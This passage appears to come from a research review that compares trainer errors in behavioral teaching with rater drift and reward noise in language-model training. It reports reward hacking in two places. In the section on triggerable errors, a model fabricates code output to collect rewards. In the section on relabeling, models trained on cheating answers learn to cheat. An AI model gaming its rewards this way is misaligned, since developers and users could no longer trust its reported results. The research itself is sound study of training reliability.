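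| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two rows show the difference between random and one-directional contradictions. Individual raters contradicted themselves about equally often on both requests. For the app, some gave the first wording the higher score and others the second, so the averages are only 1 point apart. For the reactor, more of the large shifts went the same way, and the averages are 15 points apart. A reward model trained on many such ratings could average out the random contradictions, but it would learn the one-directional ones as if they reflected a real difference in harm.

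The two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, though. The first asks how to override the controls while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the second less worrying. Their different ratings would then come from a misunderstanding of reactors rather than from their values, but would still bias the labels.

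### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful. The more consistent half scored them 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If careless raters really are more lenient, their errors won't cancel out, and a model trained on their labels will be too permissive.

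This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, without repeated items. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided the variance of a person's scores within each theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's scores at random. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied about as much within a theme as they would in a random group.

A thoughtful rater can have a high ratio. Someone who gives every privacy question a 70 looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a harmless privacy question and 90 to a dangerous one, but the second person may be judging each request on its details. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that people who contradict themselves are lenient, because it could instead mean that people who condemn whole topics are stricter than people who make distinctions within them.

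The same problem affects the most striking result. When the researchers filtered out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. In the simulation, described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

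So verdicts depend on who votes, at least when panels are small. But since both halves changed some verdicts, a number of these requests were probably close calls that any change in the panel could reverse. The changes also don't show that the filtered verdicts were better, because there are no established correct answers about harm to check them against. The filtered verdicts were stricter, as one would expect after removing the more lenient half of the raters.

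The researchers found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were, and that the raters did not divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

### Other explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections to their view that many ratings don't reflect real preferences. One is that contradictions average out with enough ratings. The request about the app supports this objection, and the request about the reactor counts against it.

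Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by giving each rater an error rate and each item a difficulty. The researchers accept that such models exist, but reply that a person with no opinion should be treated differently from a person whose opinion depends on the wording, and that a single model of noise would fail to distinguish them. This is a fair point about interpretation, but a model could still predict well without making the distinction.

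Inattention is a simpler explanation for the contradictions. The researchers reply that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that the contradictions varied with wording and content. But passing a check shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment. One person gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt a score of 91 on one occasion and 50 on another, which looks very much like inattention. For a reward model, the cause of the errors may matter less than whether they tend to go in one direction.

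Some people also expect human ratings to become less important as developers turn to rewards that a program can check. The researchers consider this possible but point out that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on human preferences.

The objection they leave most open is that the practical effect may be negligible. They trained no reward model, so they can't say whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve one. Wu's experiments with deliberately flipped labels suggest that random contradictions would shrink score gaps well before reducing accuracy. But the contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms were not all random, and nobody has tested their effects.

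### Observers who drift

Behavior analysts faced the problem of changing standards long before AI models were trained on human ratings. Their experiments depend on observers who watch a child and record, say, each disruptive act. Alan Kazdin's *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment* (1977) reviews the weaknesses of such records, including observer drift, a gradual change in how observers apply a definition. An observer who counted every whispered word as disruptive in September may ignore most whispers by December. If treatment began in between, the records will show an improvement even if the child behaves exactly as before.

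Agreement between observers is weak evidence that they haven't drifted. Two people who work together and compare notes can relax their standard at the same pace and keep agreeing while both move away from the written definition (third row of the first table). Observers who work in separate groups may drift apart, so that an apparent difference between two classrooms is really a difference between two pairs of observers.

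Earlier experiments had shown that observers' standards shift easily. John Reid reported in 1970 that trained observers became much less accurate when they believed nobody was checking their work. In 1973 Romanczyk and colleagues found that observers agreed more with a checker when they knew about the check, and that they adjusted their criteria to suit whichever checker they expected. These reactions to being watched can occur within a day, so they are a separate problem from slow drift. But they mean a known check can make observers look more reliable than they usually are.

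### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

Measuring drift in one person requires showing them the same thing again after a delay. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher scored seven research ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six new ideas from an AI system and one control idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field, which was the same both times. The researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated.

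The average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance, and the data don't establish as much drift as the study's title suggests.

The changes in individual scores are much clearer, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average rise. Test-retest reliability was 0.59 on the study's measure, where 1 means perfect consistency. For any single researcher, a change of less than 4.4 points could be ordinary inconsistency. Scores for clarity were even less stable than those for originality. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the length of the delay did not explain the changes.

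The researchers' priorities seem to have changed less. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much originality, clarity and six other qualities counted toward each overall score, and found no significant change between rounds. Most reward models used in AI training learn from comparisons. If a rater becomes more generous and adds half a point to everything, scores from different weeks are no longer comparable, but two answers judged at one sitting keep their order. A change in priorities, such as caring more about detail and less about brevity, would distort those comparisons too.

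The experiment also shows how drift can look like progress. After the first round, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the researchers' scores and let it choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score for the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each person's change on the control, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones, with no sign of a real gain.

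The adjustment may still have helped. The confidence interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes a true improvement of 0.29. The correction is also noisy, because it uses only one control idea per person and individual scores moved a lot. It is safer to conclude that the raw improvement was no evidence of success, because scores for an idea that nobody had changed improved as much.

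The two readers in the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues also changed, in opposite directions. The phrase annoyed the first reader in 11.5% of sentences from 2026 papers in the main set and 17.9% in a set labeled later. For the second reader, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The first reader reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase after seeing so many examples. Since the readers saw sentences from different sources in random order, this should have affected all sources alike and left comparisons between them mostly sound.

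### Longer runs of the same label

Fatigue may be detectable in labels even when no rater sees the same item twice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. The students labeled a short training set and then seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

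Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labeling would produce. The steepest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall figure of 0.76, which counts as excellent by convention, does not show this decline.

The students also became more likely to give consecutive tweets the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the students were labeling with little thought.

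The mix of tweets could partly explain longer runs of the same label. In the finished dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets in those proportions arrive in random order, a perfectly attentive rater will produce runs that average 1.6 tweets. With only 5% positive tweets, the average would be about 1.8. Longer runs are therefore suspicious mainly when the mix has stayed the same.

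Speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. They spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the ones they disagreed on. Tweet length also made little difference.

The best predictor was how close together in time the three students had labeled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
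|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Drift would produce this pattern if each student's standard changed independently from day to day. But the early batches had the shortest gaps and the least tired students, so the effects of time apart and fatigue are hard to separate. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at the university. Agreement of 0.98 within a minute is so high that the students may have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

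Kazdin's warning applies here as well. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of quality, but three people who label a tweet in the same minute may be in the same mood and make the same mistake. No student labeled the same tweet twice, so the study measured growing disagreement between students, not whether any one of them had drifted or which of them stayed closest to the guidelines.

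### A proposed test for strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a proposal with no data from raters, centers on the idea that raters can drift together. Its hypothesis is that people who label distressing material under pressure come to prefer answers that immediately comfort the user and validate everything the user feels. If many raters work for the same company under the same conditions, they may all shift in the same direction.

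The arithmetic behind this concern is simple. Let f be the share of judgments made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer. The observed preference becomes

p + fδ

If a fifth of the judgments come from strained raters, and strain adds 15 percentage points to their preference for an answer, a 50% preference is measured as 53%. Collecting more labels does not reduce this error, because it is systematic.

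Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. A standard formula from survey research divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on a 50% preference is then about 14 percentage points, but a developer who assumed independence would report 3.

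Training can enlarge a small shift. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal case, an extra reward of Δr multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(Δr/λ). A 3-point shift adds 0.12 to the reward, so with a λ of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over its rival by 3.3.

These inputs are all illustrative, because nobody has measured how many preference judgments come from strained raters, how much strain changes those judgments, or how similar raters at one company are to each other. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who do related work but don't usually compare chatbot answers.

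The proposed audit would test AI models rather than people. It would give each model 200 prompts, some about grief, loneliness or crisis and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, these measurements should differ markedly between the distressing and the neutral prompts. A first trial would check whether the measurements are reliable, using three versions of one open model saved at successive stages of training.

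Even a clear positive result would not establish the cause, since a company may have designed its model to be comforting. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires each rater's judgments in order and a record of what the rater had seen before each one. The companies that hold such records have not released them.

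## How far findings about people carry over to AI models

Behavior analysts ran their experiments on children, students, rats and pigeons. Applying the results to AI models takes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trainer's errors lower the contingency between right answers and reward.
2. In people, a lower contingency slows learning or misdirects it.
3. AI training also depends on contingency.
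4. So trainers' errors should affect AI models much as they affect people.

The first premise is arithmetic, so it holds for any learner. The second is mostly true, but contingency alone doesn't determine how much people learn. The two children in Owsiany's study learned at a contingency of 0.25, while most of the students in Hirst's study failed to master their task at 0.5. Misplaced rewards also tended to do more harm than missed ones at the same contingency.

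Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, argues that one formula could describe how both children and reinforcement learning algorithms learn. The formula multiplies the learning rate, the value of the reward, a factor that shrinks with delay, and the contingency ΔP. If delay halves a reward's effect and mistakes in giving rewards halve the contingency, the child learns a quarter as much from each right answer. If the contingency is zero, the child learns nothing, however good the reward. This is a hypothesis without new data, and Cesarano accepts that the formula doesn't prove children learn this way.

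### Contingency in machine training

The clearest evidence for the third premise comes from training on answers that a program can check, because researchers can set the error rate exactly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and a set of tests marked each one right or wrong. The researchers then changed some of the marks at random. They describe the quality of the marks with a number J, which is the same quantity as the contingency.

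They used a common training method called GRPO, which scores each program against the others written for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. On average, right programs then score higher than wrong ones by J/σ. If p is the share of wrong programs and η the learning rate, p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, wrong programs become rarer. When J is zero, nothing changes on average, and when J is negative, wrong programs take over. Nothing changes at p = 1 either, because rewards can't strengthen right programs if the model never writes one, just as they can't strengthen a boy's choice of the right shape if he never picks it.

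The model solved 12.8% of test problems before training.

| Contingency | Right programs denied a reward | Wrong programs given a reward | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results closely follow the contingency, which is good evidence for the third premise. The two rows at 0.3 also match the usual finding in people that misplaced rewards do more harm than missed ones.

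The formula suggests a reason. When 12.8% of programs are right, J/σ is 1.56 if the only errors are missed rewards and 0.68 if the only errors are misplaced ones. With misplaced rewards, a model that is mostly wrong receives far more unearned rewards than earned ones, so the earned ones stand out less. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, since many groups contain no reward at all when 70% of earned rewards go missing. Once 90% of programs are right, missed rewards do more harm than misplaced ones. This resembles Hronek and Kestner's finding that misplaced points do less damage to people who started with error-free treatment and had already stopped clicking.

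Rad and colleagues explain the difference with a result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, because in it errors disappear faster when no rewards are missed. They also conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final performance, though their training runs were too short to confirm this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen.

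### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors in rewards with errors that depend on some feature of the answer. They taught two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate rates of random error mostly delayed learning. Denying rewards to right answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

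Unearned rewards with a consistent trigger did more damage. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned a reward, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under error-free rewards. When the trigger was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, because the model had learned to write code it could not run and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic, whereas it could still do the arithmetic after opening with "Certainly".

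The rate of reward errors at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because the model's behavior changed that rate. In another condition, near misses earned rewards, and within about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn one. Errors programmed in the clinic usually stay at a fixed rate, so the closer human parallel is a parent who gives in at the tenth scream, whose error rate goes up if the child screams more.

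Rewarding wrong answers some of the time may harm people's learning more than models'. Gupta and Joshi found that a trigger that earned a reward only half the time did not come to determine the model's answers. For two of the three boys taught by DiGennaro Reed and colleagues, rewarding half of the wrong answers was as harmful as rewarding all of them. One possible reason is that the model's training method compares several answers to the same question, so it favors a right answer that always earns a reward over a wrong one that sometimes does. A boy who is earning tokens for choosing the wrong shape may never compare the two.

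Findings about people are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI models than to its size. Both people and models generally learn less well when rewards depend less reliably on what they do, but the same rate of reward errors can lower a model's performance by a few points or eliminate nearly all of it.

### Many raters and one child

A reward model learns from thousands of judgments by many people, so other raters can outvote one person's mistakes. If five raters each make independent mistakes on 20% of items, their majority is wrong on only about 6%. A child learns from one teacher's responses one at a time, so when the teacher mistakenly says "Good job!" after the child says "pilot", there are no other judgments to outweigh the error.

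The order of feedback matters too. A single false "Incorrect" may make a person abandon a correct name. A reward model trained on a shuffled dataset can't abandon an answer early like this, because the researchers have already chosen which answers it will see.

Averaging removes errors only when they are independent, though. Adding more similar raters would not remove the one-sided shift that Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings of the two reactor requests. AI judges also tend to make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models together were worth about two independent votes. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect models to tolerate random mistakes better than children do, but this reasoning does not extend to biases that raters share.

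### Relabeling the past

Developers can also correct stored labels and retrain from an earlier copy of the model, which nobody can do with a child. Relabeling can succeed where cleverer methods fail. In a study by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi review, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers.

The advantage depends on knowing which labels are wrong and on going back far enough. Egashira and colleagues mixed error-free rewards in with the faulty ones. With one error-free step in every 10, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required one in every 2, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

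Errors can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train new models on answers written by older ones. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, also in the survey, only 1.2% of such answers contained cheating. Yet two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering out the cheating answers beforehand prevented this. The child's disadvantage may also be smaller than it looks, since most learners in the teaching experiments recovered quickly once the errors stopped.

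### Thresholds don't carry over

The 85% accuracy that most of Bergmann's undergraduates tolerated, and the 80% that clinics often accept, come from particular tasks and reward schedules, so we can't assume they apply to AI models. Tolerance also varies too much between AI models for a single figure to cover them all. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

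The survey also cites a comparison of AI judges in which those that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate made it better. The resemblance to the clinical threshold is probably a coincidence, because accuracy depends on how often the learner is right. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but provides a contingency of zero. *Strengthening the procedural fidelity research‐to‐practice loop in animal behavior* (Kodak, Bergmann and Waite, 2022), which applies the human findings to animal training, makes the related point that different measures of fidelity can lead to different conclusions.

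A threshold measured before training may not hold throughout training. In one surveyed study, a checker without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Even if it accepted every right answer, its contingency (the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones) would fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models improved. The only boundary that seems to carry over from people to AI models is zero contingency, below which rewards favor wrong answers.

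### Feedback as a message

People treat "Correct" and "Incorrect" as statements about their answers and form rules from them. In ordinary reward training, the reward only makes an answer more or less probable. This could explain why a negative contingency affected the two kinds of learner differently. At a contingency of −0.5, most of Hirst's students in the 25% group scored no better than guessing. The model that Rad and colleagues trained at −0.1 lost almost all of its ability, though the true contingency may have been lower because overlong programs also scored zero. Results that depend on people's rules, such as how long they keep using a wrong name after feedback improves, may therefore have no counterpart in models.

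Trainers also use feedback to communicate. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In two practice runs, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third run, every dog took the slow route.

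| Dog's earlier behavior | Median feedback on the first step of the slow route | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +24 | +9.8 |
| Took the slow route | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −18 | −10.8 |

People whose dog had been bad usually praised it for taking the slow route, while the others usually punished the same step. A fidelity checker with a fixed list of right answers would count the praise as a commission error. But the praise may be good teaching, because the slow route was an improvement for those dogs, and Skinner's shaping also rewards improvement.

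COACH, the system that MacGlashan and colleagues built in response, treats feedback as a measure of improvement:

A(a) = Q(a) − V

Here Q(a) is the long-term value of an act and V is the value of what the learner does now. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10. Its trainer gives the middle route +5 when the dog usually takes the worst route, and −5 once it usually takes the best. The formula can also explain some missed rewards, because feedback for the best route falls to zero once the dog always takes it. A program designed to receive the same reward for a route every time might then lower its estimate of that route's value.

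This reply is convincing for live training. For language models, much of the problem disappears because the usual methods already rely on relative judgments. Raters compare two answers, and GRPO subtracts the average score for each question. Single ratings collected over months, such as a thumbs-up, still have the problem, because users who rated an answer highly last year may reject the same answer after seeing better ones.

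### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for a randomly chosen half of its answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by more than 20 percentage points from 49.4%, although random rewards should teach nothing if training depends on a contingency between answers and rewards.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain in points |
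|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The third row is even stranger than the fourth. Right answers never earned a reward and some wrong ones did, so the contingency was negative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the model still needed mostly sound reasoning to match them.

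The effect did not generalize well. Random rewards left the performance of OLMo2 and Llama models about the same or made it worse. On AIME 2025, a set of contest problems newer than the models, correct rewards worked clearly better than random and other substitute rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The gain comes partly from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run any. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to almost 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's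 score by 21.6 points.

It is less clear why random rewards strengthen this habit. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. They calculate that clipping favors whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards average out. When they removed clipping, scores no longer rose reliably, and some runs improved or declined by chance.

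Other papers disagree. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by accident.

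Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these accounts on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. They took two copies of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its first stage of training, which used mostly web text, and the other saved early in the next stage, which used more task-focused material. They then trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained an average of 4.5 points from one set of answers and 13.7 from another, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must have come from the model itself.

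In a second test, the researchers replaced the questions with random symbols. When they kept an instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed it, no run passed 23%. These best-run figures overstate how useful random rewards are, because training on them raises some runs' scores and lowers others', and identifying the best run requires a test with correct answers. The averages from the first experiment are a fairer guide.

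Random rewards therefore don't refute the third premise. They carry no information about which answers are right, but they can bring out a habit the model already has, which helps if the habit happens to be good. Staddon and Simmelhag reached a similar conclusion about Skinner's pigeons, in which free food seemed to bring out natural feeding behavior. So a rising score doesn't prove that the feedback was good, especially if the only model tested was a Qwen model.

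### Behavior that outlasts its rewards

Animals rewarded for a behavior only some of the time often keep doing it longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. If this effect carried over to AI models, missed rewards would make them slower to learn a behavior but also slower to lose it.

Animals that were rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer after rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time. This effect is well established when different animals receive the two kinds of training. It is less reliable when the same animal receives both, according to Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*. They compare an experiment on rats, by Kruse and Overmier, with one on people, by Svartdal. The rats persisted longer with the lever that had produced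 a reward half the time, but the people persisted longer after the signal that had always led to a reward. This may be because the rats had a separate response for each signal, while the people had one response for both.

One explanation for the usual effect is that an animal used to missed rewards takes longer to notice that rewards have stopped altogether. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which a learner that tracked the time since its last reward showed the effect.

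In a simpler learner, behavior that was rewarded less often stays weaker after the rewards stop. Suppose the learner predicts the reward for an act and corrects its prediction by 10% of the error each time. After ten missed rewards in a row, a prediction that started at 1 has fallen to 0.35, and one that started at 0.5 has fallen to 0.17.

GRPO differs because it compares each answer's score with the average for that question. If every answer scores zero, none differs from the average, so the model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the chance of reward to zero. A model trained this way would keep its behavior indefinitely after rewards stopped, whatever its earlier reward schedule. To test whether partial reward makes a behavior last longer, researchers would have to start rewarding something else. They could train two copies of a model until both use one answer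 format equally often, rewarding every such answer in one copy and half of them in the other. They could then reward a different format and measure how long the old one lasts.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how missed rewards affect a model's persistence. The nearest result is in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), where reinforcement learning made a model more likely to repeat its old actions after the researchers replaced its task, in all three simulated environments. That experiment measured persistence but did not vary how often the model missed a reward. Researchers have tested other effects from animal learning in language models. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that models trained first without rewards and then with them did slightly better than models rewarded throughout, as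 Tolman's rats did in mazes. So the test of missed rewards is probably missing because nobody has tried it.

### Grading the four pairs

The opening table pairs each common teaching error with a rater error and lists a prediction about both. A prediction is "supported" here if evidence from both people and AI training agrees with it, even if there are exceptions.

The first pair is a poor match. When a checker wrongly denies a reward, the right answer scores zero and the model becomes less likely to repeat it. A skipped comparison has no such effect, because it never enters the data. The fourth pair has the least evidence. Trainers' standards change, but the experiments measured the trainers' judgments, not their effect on what a learner learns.

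| Pair | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI training | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reward and skipped item | Two children learned at every level of missed rewards; other learners did worse | Random missed rewards mostly delay learning; skips that depend on the item can mislead a reward model | Partly supported |
| Wrong reward and flipped label | Usually more harmful than missed rewards, with exceptions | Misplaced rewards cost more at equal contingency, and much more when a model can trigger them | Supported |
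| Late reward and late key press, or one score for a whole answer | Delay slows many learners, but evidence that it strengthens the wrong act is weak | Late presses and whole-answer scores do credit the wrong acts; a rater's slowness with stored text does not | Partly supported |
| Changing standard and rater drift | Trainers judge the same act differently as a learner improves; effects on learning unmeasured | Individual scores shift over weeks; nobody has measured what a model learns from drifting labels | Untested |

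## Remedies tested on trainers, and whether they work for raters

A supervisor in a clinic can check a trainer's work against a written procedure. Developers often have no such standard for raters, because they use raters to find out what people prefer. Remedies that work on trainers should therefore carry over best to rating tasks that have a right answer, such as checking a date, and worst to matters of taste.

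### Showing, practicing and correcting

In behavioral skills training, an instructor explains a procedure, demonstrates it, has the trainee practice it, and gives feedback until the trainee meets a set standard. In *Training University Psychology Students to Teach Multiple Skills to Children with Autism*, the first three students, two of whom had first scored 1%, needed only three sessions with immediate feedback to reach at least 96%. The first two students still scored at least 98% in a test of whether the skill generalized and in a later follow-up.

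*Findings across practitioner training studies in special education* (Brock, Cannella-Malone and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 118 single-case studies of staff training, mostly with special education teachers and their assistants. Training improved fidelity in 521 of 626 comparisons (83%), and behavioral skills training did so most consistently. Fidelity also tended to be higher when training included modeling, written instructions or spoken feedback.

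The average effect size was d = 2.48, where d is the improvement divided by a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person after training would do better than about 99% of people before it. Effects in education are rarely that large, but many trainees start near zero, as two of the psychology students did, and people may teach more carefully while a researcher is watching.

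The children seem to benefit too. *Behavioral Skills Training With Adult Interventionists* (Smith and Mattson, 2024) reviewed 30 studies, 22 of which reported outcomes for children, and the effects were positive. *Exploring Characteristics of Interventionist Training Associated with Improved Learner Outcomes* (Anderson, Kozluk and colleagues, 2023) found that learners did better when their trainers had improved more, but that it made no difference whether the trainers had received the full package or only feedback. The trainers' fidelity may therefore matter more than the method used to train them.

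The counterpart for raters is a calibration round, in which they judge the same practice items, compare their answers with a reference and discuss the differences. Zamaraeva and colleagues used something close to this, without the feedback. Four people judged whether sentences from scientific papers rejected a straw man, meaning a position that no competent researcher would defend. They had a written definition, invented examples and 30 practice sentences, but still applied very different standards. Among sentences that one reader had found unobjectionable, one coder saw straw men in 31%, another in 7% and a third in 3%.

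Instructions and practice evidently did not give these coders a common standard. Feedback, the part of the clinical package missing from their preparation, might have. But feedback would have needed a reference answer, so someone would have had to decide whether the coder at 31% or the one at 3% was right.

### Regular feedback on performance

Staff tend to follow a plan less closely when nobody reviews how they carry it out. Mevers, Gansle and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Treatment Plan Implementation in Schools*, combined 29 articles and found that staff carried out plans poorly at first and got worse before anyone intervened. Showing them data on their own performance was highly effective. So was self-monitoring, if staff also had supports such as reminders in their surroundings. Follow-up meetings that did not review the data had no effect.

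*Coaching with Performance Feedback as Teacher Professional Development* (Levi-Nielsen, 2022) found that coaching with feedback increased teachers' use of the skills they were learning by 227% across 52 single-case studies. At that rate, a teacher who praised good work 20% of the time would come to praise it about 65% of the time. The results varied by skill and were statistically significant for 7 of the 13 kinds of skill. Unpublished studies did not differ reliably from published ones, so the average is less likely to reflect only the successes that reached journals.

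Merle, Thayer and colleagues (2021) found a similarly large effect (g = 2.32, on nearly the same scale as d) for general education teachers, from 122 effects in 28 articles. Those effects cover 15 strategies, so the overall effect can't be attributed to feedback alone. Strategies that combined more techniques worked better. *A Systematic Review of Goal Setting and Performance Feedback to Improve Teacher* (2022) reports consistent benefits when coaches showed teachers graphs of their data and let them set their own goals.

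Most of these studies compared people's performance before and after they received help. *Improving Therapist Fidelity During Implementation of Evidence-Based Practices* instead compared therapists who took only a three-day workshop with therapists who also received coaching and feedback on videos of their sessions, and it found a more modest benefit. The coached therapists did better in four of eight areas. Both groups scored above 3 out of 5 in seven of the eight, so the workshop had left less room for improvement.

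For raters, feedback could be a weekly report on their factual errors and how often they contradicted themselves. If raters are like teachers, a meeting that only urges everyone to be careful will do little. But a report on how often a rater agrees with colleagues gives the rater a reason to guess what colleagues will say, much as Romanczyk's observers adjusted their criteria to suit whichever checker they expected. The evidence for giving raters feedback comes mainly from these school results, and the teachers, unlike raters, were learning procedures that somebody had already written down.

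### Boosters when skills fade

Not all trained staff maintain their skills. Of three therapists who learned discrete-trial teaching, one followed the procedure perfectly for eight weeks, while another had fallen below the required standard after two. Booster sessions, which repeat some of the original training, restored teachers' classroom-management skills that had declined over 12 months, both in role-play and in real lessons.

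These experiments were small, but they suggest scheduling boosters by measured performance instead of at fixed intervals. A booster every six months would have come far too late for the second therapist and wasted the first one's time. Problem behavior can return when fidelity is poor, so the learner may need help too. *Evaluation of a booster arrangement in mitigating the effects of treatment integrity* (Courtemanche, 2022) examined booster sessions as a way to protect the learner's gains during these periods.

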